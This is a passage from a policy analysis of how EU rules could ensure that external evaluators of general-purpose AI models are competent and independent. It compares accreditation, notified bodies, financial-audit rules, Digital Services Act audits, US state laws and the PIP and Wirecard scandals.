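Accreditation could also solve the problem of judging evaluators whose work is confidential. Assessors under a duty of secrecy could read reports that an evaluator cannot publish, interview the people who wrote them and watch a test in progress. Trials on models of known ability would become a formal part of accreditation, through the comparisons that ISO/IEC 17025 requires. An accredited evaluator would also be better able to criticise a provider, because the provider would find it harder to drop the evaluator on the pretext that it was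 unqualified.

Soder and Oueslati also argue from other industries, asking how general-purpose models can escape third-party assessment if syringes and boilers cannot. The comparison supports outside assessment more clearly than accreditation, since another of their examples, the yearly audit of very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, uses auditors who need no official designation. Medical devices do go through notified bodies, and they provide the best evidence of how such a system can fail.

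### The breast-implant scandal and its consequences

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants under a quality system that TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not inspect the business records or order tests of the implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, by which time an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

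In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland's designation was valid throughout, but the law required too little of inspections, and a dishonest manufacturer could easily prepare for them.

A provider could play the same trick on an accredited AI evaluator by giving it one version of a model and selling another. Accreditation would not reveal this, so the evaluator would need a right to rerun some of its tests on the public model after release and to report any difference.

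The EU tightened the system in two stages. In 2013 the Commission introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states help examine notified bodies, and recommended surprise audits of manufacturers at least once every three years. A new regulation on medical devices, adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021, made surprise audits compulsory at least once every five years and required every notified body to reapply for designation.

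Capacity then ran short. The EU had around 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012 and about 20 with the new designation in May 2021. By January 2023 there were 36. Figures that the Commission published at that time show how far behind they were:

| Medical-device certificates | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Old certificates still valid in 2022 | 22,793 |
| Of these, due to expire between January and May 2024 | 17,095 |
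| Applications under the new regulation by October 2022 | 8,120 |
| New certificates by October 2022 | 1,990 |

Three-quarters of the old certificates were due to expire within five months, but the notified bodies had completed only about a quarter of the applications they had received. To avoid losing devices that hospitals needed, the EU postponed the deadlines in March 2023 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others.

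Stricter designation was one of several causes. Some bodies merged, British ones lost their status after Brexit, and many manufacturers applied late or with incomplete evidence. Some of the bodies that disappeared may have been poor ones, so the figures do not show that the reform was a mistake. But they do show that raising the standard for assessors and the demand for their work at the same time can overwhelm a mature industry.

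There are far fewer AI evaluators than there were notified bodies. If eight evaluators could test for a given risk and a new scheme cut their number in the same proportion as the fall from 80 to 20, two would remain. This shortage would directly reduce external testing, because the Code excuses providers that search for a qualified external evaluator and fail to find one.

### The case against accrediting now

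Accreditation requires agreed test methods, and the methods for testing advanced models are unsettled. Anka Reuel told NPR that researchers have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, says that only a limited number of established procedures produce AI test results that are statistically valid, reproducible and traceable enough for conformity assessment. It said this when announcing a partnership with a firm that sells such a procedure, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. The partner runs its platform under a quality system "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, which is a weaker claim than accreditation.

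This objection is weaker than it looks, because ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use its own method if it can show that the method works. Computer security has a precedent in Common Criteria, an international scheme under which accredited laboratories attack products such as smart cards and rate the time, skill and equipment that a successful attack would take. That work is open-ended and adversarial, much like trying to defeat an AI model's safeguards. But the laboratories have two advantages that evaluators of AI models lack. A smart card's design stays the same for years, and the laboratories share decades of experience in rating attacks.

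Finding qualified people to assess the evaluators is a harder problem. An accreditation body has few staff who can tell whether a team has brought out a model's full abilities, so it would have to borrow experts from other evaluators, which compete with the candidate, or from AI companies, which are the candidate's customers. Accreditation also typically lasts up to five years, with checks at least every two years, while models change within months. An accreditation from the previous year would not have shown that AISI's safeguards had fallen behind the models it tested in July 2026.

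Designation has been slow under the AI Act. The rules on notified bodies took effect in August 2025. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that in October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), a large certifier, was still working toward designation and could offer its service for biometric AI only as a pilot. The European Union postponed the requirements for biometric and other listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2027, citing late standards and the late creation of national authorities. The postponement gives BSI less reason to hurry, so its case is weak evidence of how fast a determined authority could designate evaluators.

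BSI's other new schemes show where demand for certificates is growing. One tests chatbots and similar applications for correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity. It is for companies that buy or sell finished products and covers none of the Code's four systemic risks. An accreditation scheme that drew on such services could certify competence in testing products rather than in evaluating systemic risks.

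A certificate can also give false comfort. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". After a disaster, a provider could point to its accredited evaluator as proof of care. Under case-by-case judgement, the provider has to defend its choice of evaluator on the merits.

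### What guidance could do and what needs a new law

The AI Office has so far chosen to score evaluators. In its summary of the October workshop report, the European Commission mentions neither accreditation nor notified bodies. It says it aims to develop and communicate "(parts of)" a scoring system, which suggests that some of the criteria may stay unpublished. Secrecy would make the scores harder to game, but evaluators could not prepare for criteria they had not seen, and those rejected could not easily challenge the result. In its November call, the European Commission raises public qualification tiers, which would come closer to accreditation, but it asks about them only for embedded evaluators.

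With guidance alone, the AI Office could publish its criteria, state that it accepts ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation as evidence of sound procedures, and list the evaluators that meet a minimum standard for each risk. It could not make listing compulsory, because the Code only requires an evaluator to be adequately qualified and independent. An evaluator without accreditation would have to be free to prove its competence in another way.

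Existing law also allows voluntary accreditation. The EU's 2008 regulation on accreditation covers voluntary as well as compulsory assessments, and it lets the Commission ask European Accreditation to develop a scheme for a particular sector, which national accreditation bodies would then run. The AI Office could not run a scheme under that regulation, and the AI Act's rules for notifying authorities suggest that it shouldn't. Article 28 bars those authorities from doing the work of the bodies they supervise. The AI Office can evaluate models itself, so an equivalent rule would bar it from running the scheme that Soder and Oueslati proposed. Leaving accreditation to national bodies, with the AI Office setting the technical criteria, would separate accrediting evaluators from evaluating models.

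A harmonised standard, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, would have more legal force than the Code. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the obligations it covers, which can include the duties for general-purpose models. According to a recital in the July regulation, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which contradicts CSET's account of why companies sign. A standard on model evaluation could require accredited evaluators without any change to the Act, and the presumption would give providers a reason to follow it. They could still prove compliance in another way, and delays to the standards for high-risk systems suggest that a standard on model evaluation would take years to write.

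Only legislation could make accreditation compulsory, bar unaccredited evaluators, take the choice of evaluator away from Signatories or create notified bodies for general-purpose models. The July regulation lets the Commission update the list of codes for notified bodies, but those codes cover types of AI systems, so the Commission could hardly use this power to add evaluators of models. The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU. The July regulation went from proposal to adoption in under eight months, so the EU can amend the Act quickly when a deadline is close.

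## Rules modelled on financial auditing

Notified bodies have to satisfy an authority before they take on a client. EU law on auditing company accounts also has entry requirements, but much of its detail concerns the auditor's later relationship with a client that chose it, pays it and may replace it. An external evaluator under the Code is in much the same position.

*Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* covers auditors of public-interest entities, such as listed companies and banks. Lawmakers wrote it after the financial crisis and acknowledged in a recital that conflicts of interest can arise because "the auditee selects and pays the auditor". They still let companies select and pay their auditors, but limited how companies can use that power.

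### How EU law restrains the company and the auditor

The shareholders formally appoint the auditor. Before they vote, the company's audit committee, normally with a majority of independent members, runs a selection procedure with transparent criteria. It must recommend at least two firms and justify its preference for one. If the board proposes a different firm, it must explain why. The company may not exclude firms with a small market share from the tender, although smaller companies do not have to hold a tender. Contract clauses that restrict the choice to particular firms, such as a loan agreement that requires one of the largest firms, are void.

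In some member states, cooperatives and savings banks must use the audit association they belong to as their auditor. Lawmakers let member states exempt these audits from the regulation because the associations are non-profit, as long as the associations follow the general principles of independence.

An auditor may not keep its client's books, take part in its management decisions or design its controls over financial information. The ban also covers other firms in the auditor's network. If one of them provides any of these services to a company that the client controls outside the EU, the law treats the damage to the auditor's independence as irreparable. The audit committee can approve services that are not on the banned list, but after three consecutive years of such work, the fees for it may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those years. The regulation also bans contingent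 fees and contains the rule on clients that provide more than 15% of an auditor's fees.

One firm can normally audit the same company for at most 10 years, under the article on rotation reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. Member states may set a shorter limit, as Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement* shows. They may also allow up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or 24 if two firms share the audit. The outgoing firm cannot audit the company again for four years. The partners in charge of the audit must leave it after at most seven years and wait three years before returning. Under a companion directive, they must also wait two years before taking a senior job at the client.

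Before a report comes out, an auditor who had no part in the work reviews it. If an auditor suspects fraud and the company does not investigate, the auditor must inform the authorities. A good-faith disclosure does not breach any confidentiality agreement.

National authorities that are independent of the profession enforce these rules. They inspect the auditors of larger public-interest entities at least every three years and others at least every six. They can demand documents, impose fines and ban auditors temporarily. Auditors must not have undue influence over the authorities' funding.

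### Using these rules for model evaluators

Several of these rules would suit AI evaluation almost unchanged. The ban on designing a client's controls would become a ban on testing safeguards the evaluator helped build, and the ban on bookkeeping would become a ban on drafting the Model Report. Review by an uninvolved colleague needs only one extra person with the right expertise. The rule on reporting fraud would help evaluators most, because an evaluator's freedom to alert the AI Office currently depends heavily on its contract. A provider and an evaluator could copy the rule into their contract, though a provider with something to hide would be the least willing to agree.

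The 70% cap is easy to calculate. A provider that has paid an evaluator €0.5 million a year for evaluations could buy up to €350,000 of other services from it each year. However, the cap counts only fees from the client's corporate group, so it would exclude Accenture's income from promoting Anthropic's tools to other businesses, no matter how much Accenture could lose by offending Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with AI companies is less precise but would more easily cover this arrangement.

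The rotation periods in the audit rules are poorly suited to AI evaluation. Ten years is longer than most specialist AI evaluators have existed, and a provider may release several major models in one year, so an evaluator could become familiar with the provider very quickly. It would make more sense to limit the number of models that one team tests in succession. Changing the team leader after about four major models would be a reasonable start, though nothing in the audit rules supports that figure.

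Requiring a provider to name two candidate evaluators would be useful even if it always hired the first, because the AI Office would learn who came second and why. But only one team may be available to evaluate loss of control. Similarly, four networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) do most audits of large companies, and a company that takes consulting advice from two of them may have only two left to choose from. Each consultancy contract between an AI provider and an evaluator would also reduce the provider's choice.

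### The audits of very large online platforms

The EU has already applied audit rules to technology companies. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the systemic risks of its service.

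The auditor must be independent of the platform and of companies connected to it. It must not have sold them non-audit services on the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may audit the same platform for at most 10 consecutive years, and its fee must not depend on the result. It also needs proven technical competence and expertise in risk management. The Commission added detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. If several organisations share an audit, each must be independent, but they can combine their expertise. This arrangement would suit AI evaluation too, because one team may understand pathogens and another may know how to run the models.

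| Rule | Company accounts | Online platforms | External evaluators under the Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses | Shareholders, after the audit committee recommends at least two firms | The platform | The Signatory |
| Contingent fees | Banned | Banned | No express rule |
| Other services | Some banned, the rest capped at 70% of the average audit fee | None on the audited matters for 12 months before and after | No express rule, but a conflict-of-interest policy is compulsory |
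| Longest engagement | 10 years, which member states can shorten or extend | 10 consecutive years | No limit |
| Inspection of the assessor | At least every three or six years | No dedicated body | No dedicated body |

Companies published the first round of platform audits in late 2024. EY audited the services of Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, FTI Consulting audited X, and a specialist firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. EY is also the financial auditor of Meta and of Google's parent, Alphabet. This does not break the rule on other services, which covers only non-audit services on the same matters. But the financial audits give EY a large and lasting commercial reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

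Before the Act passed, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that a handful of very large clients would have considerable power over the firms that audit them. The market for AI evaluation has similarly few buyers.

The auditors' main difficulty was the lack of agreed criteria. The Act requires "reasonable" and "effective" measures against systemic risk but does not specify how auditors should assess them. Under the delegated regulation, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and EY relied partly on its clients' definitions of ambiguous terms. Critics object that an auditor can then confirm that a platform followed its procedures without establishing whether those procedures reduced any risk. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which included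 some of the most disputed subjects.

However, several reports in the first round of audits reached negative conclusions about particular duties, even though the platforms had chosen and paid the auditors. This is some evidence that company-paid assessors will report failures to meet a clear rule, such as a duty to publish certain information. It is weaker evidence that they would contradict a client's assessment of a complicated risk. The Code's evaluators have more freedom to do so, because they run their own tests rather than only reviewing the provider's reasoning.

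### Proposals to audit AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine an AI company as a whole, not only its individual models. Audits would cover areas including the company's computing hardware, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety, because a model can cause harm inside the company even if the company never releases it. Auditors would verify the company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

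Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, it can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion. They regard the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally, with the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The upper two are not yet feasible. An evaluator under the Code could usefully label its work this way, since a reader might otherwise mistake a week of testing through an ordinary interface for a full examination of the company.

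The proposed "auditor of auditors" for AI is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. The PCAOB is a non-profit body that inspects audit firms, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. The AI body would also need final government approval of its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Separately, the evaluation field would set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities.

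They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Standard terms would stop a company from offering better conditions to a friendlier firm, but not from choosing that firm for its conventions or reputation. They also recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of auditors' quality. If AI companies paid a large share, they would have influence over the body that assesses their auditors. EU audit law protects supervisors from influence by the auditors they oversee, and an AI scheme would need the same protection against influence by providers.

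The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate models or could become auditors, and so would work under the proposed rules. Contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim. Their experience makes the account of practical obstacles more credible. However, their organisations could benefit from the rapid growth in demand for audits that the proposal calls for, which is a reason to be careful with that recommendation.

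Kalkar and colleagues start from "independent verification organisations", a term in recent American bills for licensed expert bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. They separate these organisations from a designation and oversight body, which would decide who qualifies and check that they continue to do so. This body could be part of a government agency or stand alone. Lawmakers would decide which risks need outside verification, so there is less danger that the organisations create work for themselves by widening the list of risks.

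Each finding would apply only to the version, use and conditions that the verifier examined. Kalkar and colleagues go further and argue that the need for verification depends on where a company uses an AI tool, not only on the model. A model may need verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. This argument is weaker for the Code's risks, because a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is about as dangerous whether or not the user reaches it through an email program. It is stronger for manipulation, where the design of the finished product matters a great deal.

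They also see the trend towards embedded evaluators as an early sign of capture by industry. But financial auditors routinely spend weeks at their clients' offices, and EU law allows this. It relies on rotation, limits on other business and inspection by an outside authority to keep them independent. Embedded AI evaluators have similar access without most of those protections, which seems to be more of a problem than where they work.

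### American state laws

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have qualified professionals audit them every year under SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Charnock and colleagues quote the law as requiring an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include publishing a framework that describes how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

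An audit of this kind differs from an evaluation under Appendix 3.5, which has to find out what the model can do. One organisation could do both jobs for a provider that operates in Illinois and the EU, but as auditor it might then have to judge whether its own evaluation was adequate. EU audit law's approach to self-review suggests using two organisations, or at least two separate teams.

California's scheme under SB 813 is voluntary, and the state's Government Operations Agency designates organisations that have shown enough expertise and independence. According to Kalkar and colleagues, organisations that want the designation must receive it by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Registration helps the state identify auditors and trace complaints, but it does not by itself show that they are competent.

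Illinois thus creates demand for auditors, while California creates a way to recognise verifiers but does not require developers to use them. Neither state combines a duty to use evaluators with a definition of their independence, as the Code does, though the Code is voluntary. A Signatory in the EU could use a Californian designation as evidence of an evaluator's expertise, but it would still have to show that the evaluator knew the particular systemic risk and did not depend on the company.

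The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would both require large developers to be assessed every six months and require the assessing organisations to be licensed through the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the American bills acknowledge the lack of standards for judging AI tools and verifiers, and rely on existing guidance instead.

### Accounts have settled standards and models do not

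A financial auditor starts with a claim by the company, for example that it has €50 million in a bank. Accounting standards define what counts as cash, auditing standards describe how to check the claim, and the auditor can ask the bank to confirm the balance. If the bank reports €30 million, the accounts are wrong.

Suppose instead that a provider claims its model cannot plan a serious cyber-attack. Nobody knows the true answer, and two competent teams can both follow the rules and reach different results. NPR reports that AI companies and outside evaluators consider evaluation science far from sufficient to ensure that systems always behave as people intend.

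The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because auditors also judge uncertain matters, such as how many of a bank's loans will go unpaid, by examining the bank's assumptions. Some facts about an AI evaluation are as easy to check as a bank balance. An auditor can establish whether the provider ran the tests it reported, gave the evaluator the agreed access and released the version that the evaluator tested. Checking these facts would make it harder for a provider to misrepresent an evaluation.

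Most of the independence rules don't need settled standards either. A fee that depends on the result creates the same bad incentive whether the evaluator is auditing accounts or testing a model for hidden abilities. If anything, a rule against such fees matters more when methods are unsettled, because an evaluator under pressure has more room to choose a convenient method.

Inspection depends much more on standards. An inspector can fault an auditor for not writing to the bank, because auditors are expected to do so, but it is harder to show that an evaluator should have tried another week of prompting. Until the field agrees on minimum practice, inspectors of AI evaluators would have to focus on obvious faults such as broken tools, missing records, unread transcripts and conclusions that go further than the tests. They would miss some poor work, but these faults are common enough to make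 inspection worthwhile.

### How Wirecard's auditor missed the fraud

The German payments company Wirecard was one of the 30 companies in the country's leading share index when it collapsed in June 2020. Wirecard conceded that about €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in accounts in Asia probably did not exist. EY had audited the company for roughly a decade and repeatedly approved its accounts. EY blamed an elaborate fraud intended to deceive investors and auditors.

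The EU regulation had applied since June 2016, so it covered the last years in which EY approved Wirecard's accounts. The fraud continued despite the regulation, and even though EY was a licensed firm with enormous resources, was subject to public inspection, and earned only a small part of its income from Wirecard. EY reportedly went three years without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money to confirm the balance directly, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee.

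Wirecard's supervisory board did not set up an audit committee until 2019, so for most of the period no specialised committee oversaw the auditor. The regulation's 10-year limit had also barely begun to matter. The case therefore does not show that the EU's independence rules are useless. But the most serious fault seems to have been that EY omitted a check, not that it had a forbidden tie to its client, and a rule on ownership or fees would not have made EY send the missing letter to the bank.

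Outsiders did much to uncover the fraud. Journalists at the *Financial Times* published allegations for years, and investors who bet against the shares raised doubts. Germany's financial regulator responded in 2019 by temporarily banning such bets and filing a criminal complaint against some of the journalists. The supervisory board then hired a second firm, KPMG, to investigate a specific question. After about six months, in April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not verify important parts of the business because evidence was missing.

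The head of the German audit oversight body lost his post after it emerged that he had traded Wirecard shares while his office was looking into EY's work. In 2023 the body fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from accepting new audits of public-interest entities. The ban probably hurt EY much more than the fine, but both came almost three years after Wirecard collapsed.

An AI evaluator that accepted the provider's description of the model would be relying on the client's documents, as EY did. The evaluator should be able to confirm which model it is testing without relying on staff who benefit from a good result. A cryptographic fingerprint of the model's parameters, recorded during the test and compared with the released version, would closely resemble the letter to the bank, provided someone other than the provider could verify it.

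### Inspection and liability after the appointment

EY missed the fraud despite its credentials, so a stricter entry test would probably not have prevented the failure. That is a reason to put more effort into examining finished work. An evaluator that expects an inspector to review its files has a reason to do the tedious checks even when the client would prefer it not to.

Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that refused them. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls, and their clients manipulated their earnings less. Countries that refuse inspections may also differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, it suggests that the possibility of inspection improves auditors'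 work, even if inspectors don't visit all of them.

Suppose ten providers each release two models a year, and each model needs evaluation for all four systemic risks. That makes 80 evaluations a year. An inspector who checked one in ten at random would examine eight files a year, and an evaluator with ten evaluations would have about a 65% chance of having at least one inspected. A small expert team could manage eight thorough inspections a year.

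The AI Office has only part of the power it would need to oversee external evaluators. If the experts it can appoint under the European Commission's July regulation found a dangerous ability that an evaluator had missed, that would be a check on the evaluator's work as well as the provider's. But the Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to providers, and the Code's duties apply to Signatories. The office may be unable to see an evaluator's working papers unless the evaluation contract allows it. A provider could show good faith by including this right in every evaluation contract.

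The planned scoring system could support inspections if the AI Office updated evaluators' scores after reading their finished work. It is unclear from the European Commission's summary whether the quality of completed evaluations will count. If it doesn't, an evaluator could keep a high score after a careless test. In its November call, the Commission raises the possibility that the AI Office would also grade embedded evaluators. If it did, its inspections would show whether the grades had predicted the quality of their work.

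Liability is the other incentive. After the Wirecard scandal, Germany raised the limit on an auditor's liability for a negligent audit of a listed company from €4 million to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. Under a similar rule for AI evaluation, a €16 million claim could put most specialist evaluators out of business, and insurers have little experience from which to price the risk. Evaluators would protect themselves by writing vaguer conclusions or declining to evaluate the most dangerous subjects.

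Liability also depends on someone being able to sue. Wirecard's investors and its insolvency administrator had clear losses and sued EY. But a provider has little reason to sue over an overly reassuring report, and a victim of a cyber-attack would struggle to prove that a better evaluation would have prevented the attack.

Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, designed to avoid a liability gap. A workable rule would make evaluators liable for false statements about their own work, such as the number of attempts they made, the version they tested or the payments they received. Evaluators can know whether such statements are true, and courts can check them. Evaluators would not be liable for failing to find an ability after a competent, honestly described search.

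Even well-funded inspections find a bad evaluation only after the provider may have acted on it. Unlike wrong accounts, which a company can restate, a model cannot be recalled once its parameters are published. Some entry test therefore remains necessary, especially for evaluators of models that a provider intends to release openly. For other evaluators, a modest threshold and an early inspection would let new organisations in while keeping them under supervision. Inspectors could always include a newcomer's first evaluation in their sample.

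Penalties would have to take into account the number of available evaluators. Germany could bar EY from taking new clients because other large firms remained. If only two organisations can evaluate a risk and a regulator bans one, every Signatory depends on the other, and some may claim that they could not find an evaluator. The regulator could instead publish its finding, require a second reviewer for the next few evaluations or limit the ban to one risk, so that the evaluator could keep working while it corrected the fault.
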